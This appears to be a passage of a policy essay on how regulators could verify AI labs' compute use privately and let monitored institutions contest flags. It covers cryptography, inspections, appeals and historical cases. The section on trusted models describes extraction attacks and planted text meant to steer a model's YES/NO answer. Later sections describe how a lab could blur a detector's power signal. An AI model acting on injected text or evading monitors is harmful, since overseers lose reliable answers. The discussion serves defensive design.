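In each round, the lab swaps the colours at random and covers every country. The regulator picks a border and uncovers the countries on either side. If their colours differ, the lab passes the round. The regulator learns nothing about the full colouring, because the colours change every time. If the lab were lying, at least one border would have the same colour on both sides. With 20 borders, the lab's chance of passing 100 rounds would be at most (19/20)^100, or about 0.6%.

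Zero-knowledge proof software uses encrypted commitments to let a lab prove a claim such as "the jobs in this log add up to less than 10^26 operations" without revealing the log. If each lab published a fingerprint of its log every day, it could not rewrite the log later to suit the question. These proofs fit claims about one lab better than questions about a group. At the end of the quarter, Labs A and C could prove that they had stayed within the limit but Lab B could not, so the regulator would learn which lab had exceeded it, even though it had asked only about the group.

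Zero-knowledge proofs need more computing power as the calculation gets larger. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, consider full zero-knowledge auditing most appropriate for audits on demand. A monitor might therefore use simpler methods for routine checks and ask for a proof when someone disputes a flag.

### An AI model that reads both sides' secrets

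Some questions can't be reduced to arithmetic, such as whether a lab's managers knew that a training run was undeclared. An inspector might need to search thousands of internal messages for the answer. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI model could read such material and return only an answer that both sides have agreed to allow.

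In one example, a regulator wants to check that a company protects its customers' private data. The regulator and the company agree on a model, a prompt and the only permitted outputs, "YES" and "NO". The model then reads the company's code and database in a sealed environment. It must keep no memory of what it has read, and both sides must be able to check that the agreed model and prompt were used.

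This proposal replaces a mathematical guarantee with trust in the model's judgement. Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the map-colouring problem by asking it whether proposed colourings of 1,000 random networks were valid. It was right only 35% of the time, though it more often wrote correct code to check the answer. Current models are much more capable, so the score is out of date, but the advice to use ordinary code for precise calculations still makes sense.

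Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version with three small open models. In one test, the models had to answer questions about a private document without revealing certain details. Questions designed to extract those details succeeded 59% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. They then trained the models to resist such questions and had a second model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. The success rate fell to between 1% and 3%.

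Even 1% would be too high for a regulator that could ask hundreds of open-ended questions. A yes-or-no answer leaks far less, but a lab could plant text in its files to try to make the model answer "NO". Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers can prepare such text in advance if the model is openly available. Keeping the model secret would make this harder, but the lab would then have to trust whoever built it.

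The advantage of Duddu and He's system over older cryptography is speed. It took 10 to 12 seconds to produce and check an answer that needed no rewriting. Duddu and He cite another system that ran a model of similar size using multi-party computation and took about five minutes per token, or fragment of a word. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours.

### When the data are false or incomplete

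Suppose Lab B reports 15,000 chips instead of 20,000. Its figure falls from 124 to 93, and the answer changes from yes to no. An enclave would sign that answer, multi-party computation would produce it without an error, and Lab B could now give a valid zero-knowledge proof. Each method shows that a computer did the agreed calculation correctly on the data it received, but not that the data were complete or true.

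A lab can also lie in subtler ways. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a lab that says 80% of its data centre serves customers when the whole site is training one model. A lab could also describe one long training run as several unrelated ones.

#### Suppliers' records

The best way to catch such lies is to check the lab's figures against someone else's. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a lab accounts for all the work its data centres could have done. Suppose the chip maker's records show that Lab B bought 40,000 chips. Customers' bills account for 20,000 of them, and the lab declares 15,000 for internal use. The other 5,000 could have done 31 × 10^24 operations, exactly the amount missing from its report. Lab B might claim that these chips were idle, but the site's power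 readings could contradict that.

Real accounts would rarely balance this exactly. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run that a lab records as 10^25 operations might take 1.5 × 10^25, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The rules would have to specify which number counts, or a lab could pass off other work as repeated operations.

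Suppliers can compare their sales records with a lab's purchase records without handing over their customer lists. The UK government's *National Statistics, Education and Transport* describes a United Nations pilot in which pairs of countries use multi-party computation to compare one country's recorded exports with the other's recorded imports. A chip maker and a lab could use the same method to compare chips sold with chips bought, and the regulator would learn only whether their totals disagreed by more than, say, 5%. This works only if the supplier is honest and the chips didn't pass through an unknown reseller.

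#### Hidden sites and spot inspections

None of these calculations would cover an undeclared data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a device to record the traffic of an AI cluster, excludes undeclared computing entirely. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat finding hidden clusters and checking declared ones as separate tasks. They point out that a cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely, so a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest check. Finding hidden sites requires different evidence, such as satellite images, intelligence and reports from staff.

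At declared sites, inspectors can compare a random selection of records with the machines themselves. If a lab has falsified the records of 5 of its 100 server halls, an inspector who checks 10 at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one. If the lab keeps cheating and an inspector makes a fresh selection each quarter, the chance over a year rises to 88%.

Because of these visits, a monitor can only partly meet the third premise. It can avoid creating a central archive, and for numerical questions it can do so with existing methods. But someone still has to inspect some raw records to check whether the private calculations are meaningful. Choosing those records by lottery keeps that access small and makes it harder for a minister to send inspectors through a particular lab's files.

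#### Penalties for false statements

A penalty will deter a lab from lying only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection, is larger than what the lab expects to gain. Suppose a false report lets a lab finish a model three months early, which is worth $500 million. With an 88% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed about $570 million, far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. A regulator could instead suspend the lab's right to run large training jobs, or require a named executive to sign each declaration and face prosecution for a deliberate lie.

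Fines would work even less well on a ministry, because taxpayers would pay them. A personal signature is more useful there, as long as prosecutors are independent enough to charge the official who signed.

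## How a monitored institution can challenge a result

Inspections and penalties can deter labs from lying, but a detector may still flag an honest lab. About half of all flags from the power detector described earlier would be wrong at a base rate of 1%. The fourth premise is that people can correct such errors without giving the monitored institution a veto.

Contestability is a monitored institution's practical ability to get a result reviewed and corrected by someone with the power to change it. An explanation alone does not give it this ability. A monitor might explain that a site's night-time power use raised its score, but the lab would still have no way to show that the meter was faulty. Transparency lets the public see how the system works in general. An audit tests the system across many cases, so it may correctly find the system accurate even if it flagged one lab by mistake.

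Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes five ways a challenge can fail, all of which could apply to a lab. The lab may never learn why the monitor flagged it. It may get a reason but no evidence it can check, or evidence but nobody to show it to. A reviewer may hear the case but have no standard for deciding it. Or the lab may win and the monitor may still leave the flag in place.

Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and benefits. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers with at least partial access to the evidence won 101 of 109, and those with no access won one of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach a court. The coding may also widen the gap. A case counted as "partial access" if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is easier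 for people with strong cases. Even with full access, challengers lost all six cases against online platforms, because Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from liability.

### Five grounds of challenge

Suppose the system gives the data centre in the invented case a 70% chance of hiding a training run. The base rate is 1%, so the odds start at 1 to 99. The detector flags 96% of guilty sites and 1% of honest ones, which makes an alarm 96 times as likely at a guilty site. The system also assumes that a guilty lab is 2.4 times as likely to hire forty training engineers:

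odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 96 × 2.4 = 2.33

chance = 2.33 ÷ (1 + 2.33) = 70%

The alarm level is 10%, so the site gets a flag. The lab can challenge that result on five grounds.

| Ground | What the lab might show | Chance if it succeeds | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is wrong | Most of the forty engineers replaced people who had left | 49% | A technical reviewer |
| The target is wrong | The run was research that the law exempts | The score no longer matters | A court |
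| The model is unsound | The detector raises false alarms at 5% of honest sites | 32% | Independent statisticians |
| The inference doesn't fit this case | A customer confirms that it rented the chips to train its own model | 13% | An inspector |
| The consequence is excessive | Copying the logs would protect the public as well as closing the site | Still 70% | A judge or other adjudicator |

Errors in the record are usually the quickest to settle because someone can compare the disputed entry with another document. Some errors change the result more than others. Without the evidence from hiring, the chance falls to 49%, still far above the alarm level. If the power readings came from another company's building, it would fall to about 2% and the flag would disappear. The monitor should recalculate after every correction and tell the lab the new result. A lab will only report the errors that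 hurt it, so the reviewer should be free to check the other entries too.

An institution that challenges the target accepts the facts but disputes whether they amount to a breach. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations for government AI systems, says a system's automated criteria should never replace the criteria in the law. If the law exempts research and the detector can't tell research from other training, the detector's criteria are broader than the law's. But a lab shouldn't be able to reopen the debate over the threshold of 10^26 operations each time it is flagged. It can contest the threshold when a legislature or regulator sets it, and after that it can contest only whether the rule covers its conduct.

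The lab's statisticians might attack the model by pointing out that Kimpson and colleagues tested their detector only on simulated data. If it raises false alarms at 5% of real honest sites, an alarm is about 19 times as likely at a guilty site as at an honest one, and the chance that this site is guilty drops to 32%. They might also object that the calculation treats the night-time work and the hiring as independent evidence, when one new customer could explain both. If the lab wins on either point, every other site's score is faulty too, and the monitor should recalculate them all, including those of companies that couldn't afford a statistician.

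An honest lab will probably rely most on the fourth ground. Even if the 70% is accurate, three in ten sites with that score are honest, and the lab may be able to show that its site is one of them. Lawfare recommends a right to present relevant factors that the system left out, such as a customer's rental contract. Suppose that 80% of honest labs could produce a customer's confirmation, and 5% of guilty ones could arrange a false one. The confirmation would divide the odds of guilt by 16, lowering the probability from 70% to about 13%. That is still slightly above the alarm level, so an inspector should check the customer's own records before closing the case.

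Finally, a lab can accept the score but object to the officials' response. If the 100,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, closing the site for thirty days costs about $144 million. Copying its job logs might take two days and not interrupt anyone's work. If officials close sites that score 70%, three in ten of those sites will be honest, so officials need to explain why a milder step would be too slow or too easy to evade.

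### What a company is owed, and what a person is owed

Most writing about challenges to AI concerns individuals rather than institutions. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that the state must treat people fairly before it takes something from them. The possible designs they describe range from precise rules, such as a fixed deadline, to looser standards, such as "within a reasonable time", and from procedural rights, such as a hearing, to substantive rights, such as having false data erased.

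One example is the American law on disputed credit card charges, which works mainly by precise rules. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, the card company has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute, and the customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. Fixed deadlines would suit AI labs well, since a lab's lawyers could argue for months about what a vaguer standard like "reasonable" means. Withholding a disputed payment does little harm, but letting a lab continue a disputed training run would be dangerous because the lab might finish the run before the dispute is resolved.

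The moral case for protecting a company is also weaker. Stewart justifies rights for individuals partly because they have less power than the organisations that score them and few alternatives. These reasons apply only weakly to a frontier lab. But Stewart also argues that challenges expose faults in the system, and this reason applies fully to labs. A false flag wastes an inspector's time at a site that follows the rules, while a site that breaks them goes uninspected.

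Companies have procedural rights in law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs investigations of AI providers, cites the right of "every person" to see their own file under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and applies it to the companies under investigation.

People who work for a monitored institution need their own protection, because its interests can conflict with theirs. If a job log shows which engineer started a suspicious run, the lab could defend itself by blaming her. Without notice of the case and a lawyer of her own, she may see her reputation damaged so that the lab can clear itself. A ministry clerk whose login appears on an altered tender faces the same risk. The institution's right to see the file can also expose the person who reported it to the monitor. If a complaint mentions a meeting of five people, the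 other four may be able to work out who wrote it even after the name is deleted.

People outside the monitored institution also have an interest in the result. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes giving people group rights to contest AI systems that affect them. When officials monitor a lab, wrongly dropping a flag may harm those people more than wrongly raising one, but only the lab has an obvious reason to appeal.

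The example of 10,000 data centres from the first section shows how this would change the results. The detector raised 96 correct flags and 99 false ones. Suppose every flagged site appeals, and the reviewers cancel 80% of the false flags and, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones. About 86 correct flags and 20 false ones remain. Precision rises from 49% to 81%, but recall falls from 96% to 86%. If a civic group or a second public body could request a review of cancelled flags, reviewers might restore some of the ten correct ones.

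### States and their treaties

A ministry has a weak claim to resist its own country's auditors, because a parliament or court can order it to open its files. A sovereign state can refuse entry to an international monitor or leave the treaty. The history of arms control suggests that, despite this bargaining power, states often accepted inspection without strong rights of appeal.

In 2026 a team at an AI safety hackathon coded 128 arms-control agreements for the authority to inspect, the burden of reporting and compliance, and the power to challenge a finding. Inspection authority and burden rose almost together, while the power to challenge lagged behind both. Treaties between two parties tended to combine inspection with heavy obligations. Treaties with many members provided more room for consultation but weaker inspection powers. The team warned that an international body for AI could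 follow the second pattern, with most states free to complain while the few with the most computing power decide what compliance means.

The coding is fairly crude evidence for this because it records whether a treaty contains a mechanism, but not whom the mechanism burdens. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks mild if judged by its mechanisms, yet it put the burden of inspection on states without nuclear weapons and did not subject the nuclear powers' arsenals to the same scrutiny. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) analysed 128 agreements from the same database, run by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Treaties without oversight would score low on both inspection and burden, which could produce much of the link between the two.

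The pattern may also be limited to one period, since Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. All of these treaties bind states that consented to them, so they are poor evidence about companies that a regulator monitors by law.

The right to challenge may matter more for AI than it did for most weapons. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that international institutions use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate that states do when they inspect each other. It expects AI monitoring to rely mainly on continuous tracking of computing power, with site visits as a backstop. When a sensor sends its readings abroad, the state has no chance to dispute them before someone flags a problem, as it could with an inspector on site.

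The Chemical Weapons Convention has a good way to let members object to an inspection without stalling it. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, which has no right to refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The inspected state can cover sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The design remains untested, because no state is publicly known to have requested such an inspection.

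### The European Union's procedure

The EU has written the most detailed procedure for challenging a case against a frontier lab. Its regulation on evaluations and proceedings entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The regulation gives the Commission very wide access to a lab's models, and the lab gets most of its rights late in the process.

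| Stage | What the Commission can do | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including everything the provider's staff can reach | Object that an outside expert isn't independent |
| Urgent measures | Keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if a breach appears likely at first sight and serious damage threatens | The regulation gives no express right to reply first |
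| Preliminary findings | Set out its provisional case and a deadline for the answer | Reply in writing and ask to see the file |
| Closure | Close the case by a formal decision | Rely on the closure, unless the Commission finds grounds to reopen |
| Fine | Fine the provider up to 3% of its annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more | Ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine |

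During an evaluation, the Commission can make a provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do. This stops the provider from learning which tests it faces, but it also removes evidence the provider might later need to show that a test was badly run. Keeping a sealed record of the evaluation with a third party would avoid this problem.

When the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the provider, and whether they have had contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. It can appoint members of the EU's scientific panel directly, and the regulation does not expressly bar it from choosing one who voted for a qualified alert about the same model. A provider can object to an expert, but the objection is grounds for ending the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the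 criteria.

#### The reply and the file

A provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. It can request more time before the deadline passes, and the Commission may ignore late submissions. The answer can't exceed 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or very roughly 39,000 words. Annexes of evidence don't count toward the limit if they are proportionate. That is ample space for disputing a meter reading and probably enough for challenging a statistical model. The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing, so a provider's engineers may never question the evaluators who tested their model.

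The provider can see the file only after it has received the findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole accessible file without redactions. They have one week to ask the Commission for a version of a document they can show their client. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them, if disclosure would hurt whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence.

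These rights don't cover the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. If the Commission used a predictive system to decide which lab to investigate, the score might well count as an internal document. The lab could then dispute the findings in detail without ever seeing the score that started the case. This does little harm if the score only led to a few questions, but much more if one wrong record causes an inquiry into the same lab every year, and each inquiry ends before the stage when the lab could see that record.

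The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider's information was incomplete or misleading, if the provider broke a binding commitment, or if the risks from the model have changed significantly. The last ground suits AI well because a lab can change an old model's risks by giving it new tools. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each new step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

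The Commission also writes the preliminary findings, reads the provider's reply and decides on the fine. Outside the Commission, only a court can change the result. The regulation therefore gives a provider a good chance to answer the case against it, but contestability, as defined here, comes rather late.

#### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations into the summer's breaches, which may be the first test. In early December 2026, a spokesperson quoted by Stanciuc said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies had earlier handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The requests for information covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use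 of their models.

So far the main dispute is over the target. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Neither company has the right to see the file until the Commission issues preliminary findings. If it does, the companies can raise the exemption in their replies of up to 50 pages and, if they lose, in court. Because the labs disclosed the incidents themselves, the cases will show how well the procedure handles a legal argument, but very little about how it would handle a disputed score.

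### Credit ratings, bank examiners and Houston's teachers

Other fields have had longer to work out when a rated party should be able to respond. The EU's regulation on credit rating agencies requires an agency to tell a company or government its rating, and the main reasons for it, at least one full working day before publication, so that the company or government can point out factual errors.

In August 2011, Standard & Poor's told the US Treasury that it was about to lower the country's credit rating. Within hours, Treasury officials found that the agency had overstated future debt by about $2 trillion. The agency corrected the number and changed its reasoning, but still lowered the rating that evening. The Treasury got the error corrected quickly, but only the agency could decide whether the correction should change the rating.

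A lab should get the same short notice before a monitor publishes a flag, because the news might frighten investors before anyone has checked the meter. But it shouldn't get notice before an inspector secures its logs, because it could stop a job and delete the records within minutes, whereas a government can't hide its debt in a day.

Bank supervision is a closer match, since examiners see confidential records and return regularly. The US Riegle Community Development and Regulatory Improvement Act of 1994 requires each federal banking agency to let banks appeal important decisions by examiners, such as a poor rating or a demand for larger reserves against bad loans. The reviewer must be an official who doesn't report, even indirectly, to whoever made the decision. The law also requires safeguards against retaliation by examiners. Without them, a bank might well decide not to appeal, because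 the same agency will supervise it for years. AI labs also depend on their governments for contracts and export permits, so a reviewer inside the monitoring agency might not reassure them.

From 2011 to 2016, Houston's school district used "value-added" scores, which estimate from pupils' test results how much a teacher contributed to their progress. Education Week (2017) reports that the scores counted for a significant part of teachers' evaluations and that the district could dismiss teachers based on those evaluations. According to Courthouse News, SAS, the software company that calculated the scores, treated its method as a trade secret and refused to share it even with the district. Neither a teacher with a low score nor the district could tell whether she had taught badly or the program had made an error, so she had no clear basis for challenging the result.

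The teachers' union sued the school district, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas had to weigh the secrecy of a private company's algorithm against the teachers' constitutional right to due process. The judge allowed the claim about unfair procedure to go to trial, and the district then settled. According to the American Federation of Teachers, Houston agreed not to use the algorithm's scores to dismiss any teacher who couldn't independently test or challenge them.

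That condition would work well for a monitor that buys its software from a private supplier. The supplier could keep its method secret if officials used the scores only to decide where to investigate. Before a penalty could depend on a score, someone acting for the lab would have to be able to test it. The case applies only partly to labs, because a teacher stood to lose her livelihood and had no way to game a formula she couldn't see, while a lab has the money and motive to look for weaknesses in the formula.

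### Disclosing the method without helping labs to beat it

To test a score, a lab needs to know how the monitor calculated it, but that information can also help dishonest labs evade detection. If they learn that the detector looks for a pulse about once a second, they can run a meaningless extra load that blurs the pulse.

Stewart would give individuals the right to change a model's inputs and see whether the decision changes, without seeing inside the model. A rejected borrower could ask whether she would have got the loan with a slightly higher income. A lab with an unlimited right of this kind could use it to evade monitoring. It could submit invented power readings to find the level that triggers the alarm. A regulator with unlimited yes-or-no questions could work out a lab's computing use just as easily.

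The conflict is much weaker for some targets, such as missed deadlines. A lab that knows the exact rule can avoid a flag mainly by meeting its deadlines, so the monitor can publish the rule in full. This is another reason to start with such targets. For detectors that a lab could evade if it knew how they worked, the monitor could publish the target, the kinds of data used and the tested error rates, and disclose the precise signal and the code only in a sealed review.

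In a sealed review, outside experts acting for the lab examine the method but can't tell the lab what they saw. They can look for faults such as the data leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan found in forecasts of civil war. The EU's rules on access to the file already provide for roughly this kind of review. Under those rules, experts who take a job with the provider or a competitor up to three years after the investigation must promptly inform the Commission.

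But secrecy also weakens the defence. An expert who sees a pulse in the readings may need to ask the lab's engineers whether a cooling pump could cause it, and asking would reveal the signal. Britain has long had the same problem with "special advocates", security-cleared lawyers who represent people in cases involving secret evidence and generally can't discuss that evidence with them. The expert can partly solve the problem by asking the engineers for a complete list of equipment that cycles on and off, without saying which cycle matters.

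Test cases could settle many disputes about the model without disclosing it to the lab. An independent adjudicator would keep a set of readings from sites whose true activity is known, including staged training runs and honest sites with unusual loads. If the lab claims that cooling pumps trigger the model, the adjudicator would run it on twenty honest sites with such pumps and report how many it flags. The adjudicator could also run a test like Stewart's, for instance by changing the number of new engineers from forty to ten and reporting whether the model still flags the lab. The adjudicator would answer the lab's question but refuse a series of questions that looked like a search for the alarm level.

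The adjudicator must be separate from the monitor, since a monitor that hears appeals against its own flags has an interest in the outcome. A court or national audit office could appoint adjudicators for a single fixed term, with pay that neither the labs nor the monitor controls. Adjudicators would need the power to order a new calculation, cancel a flag or limit a measure. They shouldn't be able to change the target, because that would let a few unelected experts rewrite a legislature's rule through appeals.

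### Who must prove what, and by when

A monitor that fined every site with a 70% chance of guilt would also fine the honest sites among them, even though 70% exceeds the standard in many civil courts, which ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated this problem with a rodeo watched by a thousand people, only 499 of whom paid. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, so a court that relied on this figure could make all thousand pay, including the 499 who already had.

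The monitor should therefore have to prove a breach with evidence about the particular lab, such as a job log or a witness, and the score should count only as a reason for having investigated. To justify an inspection, the monitor would need to show only that its records are accurate as far as it knows and that the calculated score passed the alarm level.

A lab holds most of the evidence, so it must produce what only it has. If it claims that a customer ran the job but refuses to show the contract, the adjudicator should be free to conclude that no such contract exists. The EU's regulation has a similar default on a smaller matter. If a company doesn't explain in time which parts of a document are confidential, the Commission may treat none of them as confidential.

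The sharpest conflict is over timing. The 100,000 chips in the invented case could pass the SB 53 threshold in about two weeks, so a lab with 21 days to reply could finish the run before its answer was due. A guilty lab would always file a challenge if doing so suspended the flag, but a lab could lose millions to a faulty meter if challenges never suspended anything. It is sensible to decide separately for each measure whether a challenge suspends it, based on how much the measure harms an honest lab and how much a guilty one could gain from delay.

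| Measure | What the monitor must show | Does a challenge pause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the logs | The score passed the alarm level | No |
| Inspecting the site | The records and the calculation appear sound | Only if the adjudicator agrees within 12 hours |
| Stopping a training run | Evidence beyond the score, and serious danger from delay | No, but it ends after seven days unless the adjudicator renews it |
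| Publishing the flag | The lab has had a working day to correct the facts | Yes, for up to a week |
| Imposing a fine | A breach, proved by evidence from the inquiry | Yes, until the adjudicator rules |

The flag would stay in place during the challenge, marked as disputed, so that officials could keep investigating without treating the case as proved. The 12-hour period comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the other periods are only starting points. Seven days, half the time the hypothetical run would need to reach the threshold, should be long enough for an inspector to read the logs and short enough to limit the damage to an honest lab.

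Labs could still try to block a result by filing one objection after another. The rules should make a lab raise every ground it knows of at once, and allow a second challenge only on evidence it couldn't have had earlier. The workload looks manageable. If all 195 flags from the 10,000 data centres led to a challenge, and each took five working days, the adjudicators would need 975 working days, about a year's work for four to five full-time staff. Disputes over the model's soundness would take far longer, but one ruling would cover every site the model scores.

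When a lab wins a challenge, the monitor should correct the record, recalculate the score and inform everyone who received the original flag, including any foreign regulator. It should also keep the disputed case, with its correct label, for testing the next version of the system. If it deleted cancelled flags, it would lose its examples of compliant sites that were wrongly flagged, and the next version might flag the same lab again.

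## Resistance by the monitored and abuse by the monitor

A lab that disputes a flag can take its evidence to an adjudicator. A powerful enough lab can also try to get the monitoring banned, switched off or quietly adjusted. The fifth premise, that others can keep the monitor in check, concerns the opposite danger, that a monitor will use its access to bully the institutions it watches.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe a similar pair of dangers from advanced AI. They build on the economists Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" between too much state power and too little. One danger is a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AI to watch and control people. The other is an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost its authority to private groups with powerful AI. Anyone designing a monitor has to guard against both, and a safeguard against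 one can worsen the other. For example, a monitor that no lab or minister can shut down will be just as hard to shut down after an autocrat takes it over.

### France's ban on profiling judges

In 2016 Michaël Benesty, a French lawyer and machine-learning expert, published an analysis of asylum decisions showing that some judges rejected almost every request while others rejected few. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) presents this as compelling evidence of bias, because the sample was large and judges received their cases at random. Benesty also helped to create SupraLegem, a non-profit website where the public could compare judges in this way.

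At hearings for a government report on open court data, a union of administrative judges complained that a website had ranked judges by their decisions on foreigners. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, one of the site's two creators, who writes as pommedeterresautee, replies that they built it to search tax cases and never meant to score judges. That may be true, but other people could still use the site to score judges.

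Parliament responded with a criminal ban proposed in *Amendement n° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018). Since March 2019, nobody may reuse the identities of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

Terlier and colleagues wanted to prevent rankings that would label one judge harsher than another, or kinder to women than to men. Some members of parliament objected that better knowledge of judges' decisions would make litigants more equal. But France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the ban, accepting that profiling could expose judges to pressure and help litigants pick a favourable court.

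The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), the largest judges' union, also objects that a presiding judge's figures partly reflect other panel members' votes, because criminal courts often decide in panels whose members change at almost every hearing. French courts don't publish dissenting opinions, so it is very hard for an outsider to tell how each member voted. This is a good reason to distrust rankings of judges, but it does much less to justify imprisoning people who compile them.

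Verfassungsblog objects that France's ban on publishing judicial analytics also covers academic research, and even ordinary legal writing that links a doctrine to a particular judge. Scholars in the United States have studied individual judges since the 1940s. Louis Larret-Chahine, co-founder of the legal analytics company Prédictice, called the law "a complete shame for our democracy" in the ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*. He expected his company to analyse whole courts instead. That would show differences between cities but hide differences between judges in the same building, like those Benesty had found.

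The ban has not given judges the protection they wanted. In 2025 the union said that another parent had confronted a judge at her son's school and practically ordered her to justify an acquittal. The parent knew the judge's name from the press, so a ban on statistics would not have prevented the confrontation. Other judges work under their maiden names to protect their children.

The union therefore asked the government to hide the names of all judges and clerks in published decisions. A working group agreed almost unanimously in the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025). Its draft law would also keep the criminal ban. Researchers and companies could obtain fuller versions of decisions under agreements with the Cour de cassation, the country's highest ordinary court, so the judiciary would choose who could study it.

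In 2026 Parliament considered hiding the names, under article 10 of a criminal justice bill. According to an amendment on the Assemblée nationale's website, the Senate had backed the idea for judges and clerks but not for lawyers. In June the Assembly voted to delete the article by adopting *Amendement n° 26* (K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues, 2026) and *Amendement n° 6* (Houlié, 2026). Houlié, who had co-signed the profiling ban in 2018, argued that anonymity would make decisions harder to understand and case law harder to analyse.

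A joint committee of both houses met on 8 July to settle their differences (Sénat, 2026). The constitutional court upheld most of the resulting law on 23 July (LCP, *Justice criminelle*, 2026). The 2019 ban on profiling appears to remain in force, whatever is in the final text about names.

### Switching off Zero Trust

Local officials in many areas of China resisted an anti-corruption system called Zero Trust by shutting it down, according to a summary by Futurism. The system compared data about officials' work and private lives, and could flag a suspicious bank transfer or a new car registered to an official's relative. Chen's 2019 report in the *South China Morning Post*, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, says the system had helped to catch 8,721 officials, although the government had tried it in only 30 counties and cities.

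A researcher on the project thought that officials might be uncomfortable with the new technology, while the newspaper suggested that it worked too well. Another possible reason is that the system was bad at explaining its conclusions, which a researcher admitted while saying that it was usually right. An official whose career depended on an unexplained alert could reasonably object.

The evidence isn't enough to show which explanation is right. The count of 8,721 officials doesn't include false alarms, and the account of the shutdowns comes largely from unnamed researchers. Either way, the design had a clear weakness, because local governments could switch off a system that monitored their own officials. Zhejiang's later system runs under a provincial discipline commission, which makes it harder for a county to switch off.

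### Pressure on the World Bank's rankings

An institution can also leave the monitor running and try to change its results. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2017 a draft put China in 85th place, down from 78th the year before. At the time, the Bank was asking its member states, including China, for more capital.

WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank later hired to investigate, found that the Bank's leaders had pressured the staff who compiled the report. The staff changed China's data on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes, and the published report put China back in 78th place. WilmerHale also found irregular changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition.

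Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, disputed the findings about her. She had since become head of the International Monetary Fund, whose board decided in October 2021 that the evidence didn't conclusively show that she had acted improperly. The Bank had already scrapped the report.

Because the Bank wanted something from China's government, the government didn't need to hide any records. A monitor of AI labs would be in a similar position if it relied on labs for computing power or its staff hoped to work for them. The Bank could have reduced the risk by fixing each country's data before anyone calculated the ranks, and by recording who asked for any later change and why. More than two years passed before staff reported the irregularities internally, in June 2020.

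### Telling a challenge from obstruction

French judges feared for their safety, Chinese officials disliked unexplained alerts, and governments often have fair complaints about rankings. But a sincere complaint can still destroy a monitoring system, so motives are a poor guide to whether an institution is obstructing one. A better test is whether anyone could still discover wrongdoing by the institution if it got everything it asked for. If nobody could, the institution is obstructing the monitor rather than challenging it.

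| What the institution or its managers do | Could somebody still find out? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A judge who has received threats asks to replace her name with a code | Yes, by comparing decisions under the code | Challenge |
| Judges ask for a ban on all comparisons between them | Hardly, because appeals reveal errors only case by case | Mostly obstruction |
| A county asks inspectors to ignore alerts until the system can explain them | Yes, if it keeps the records and auditors still visit | Challenge |
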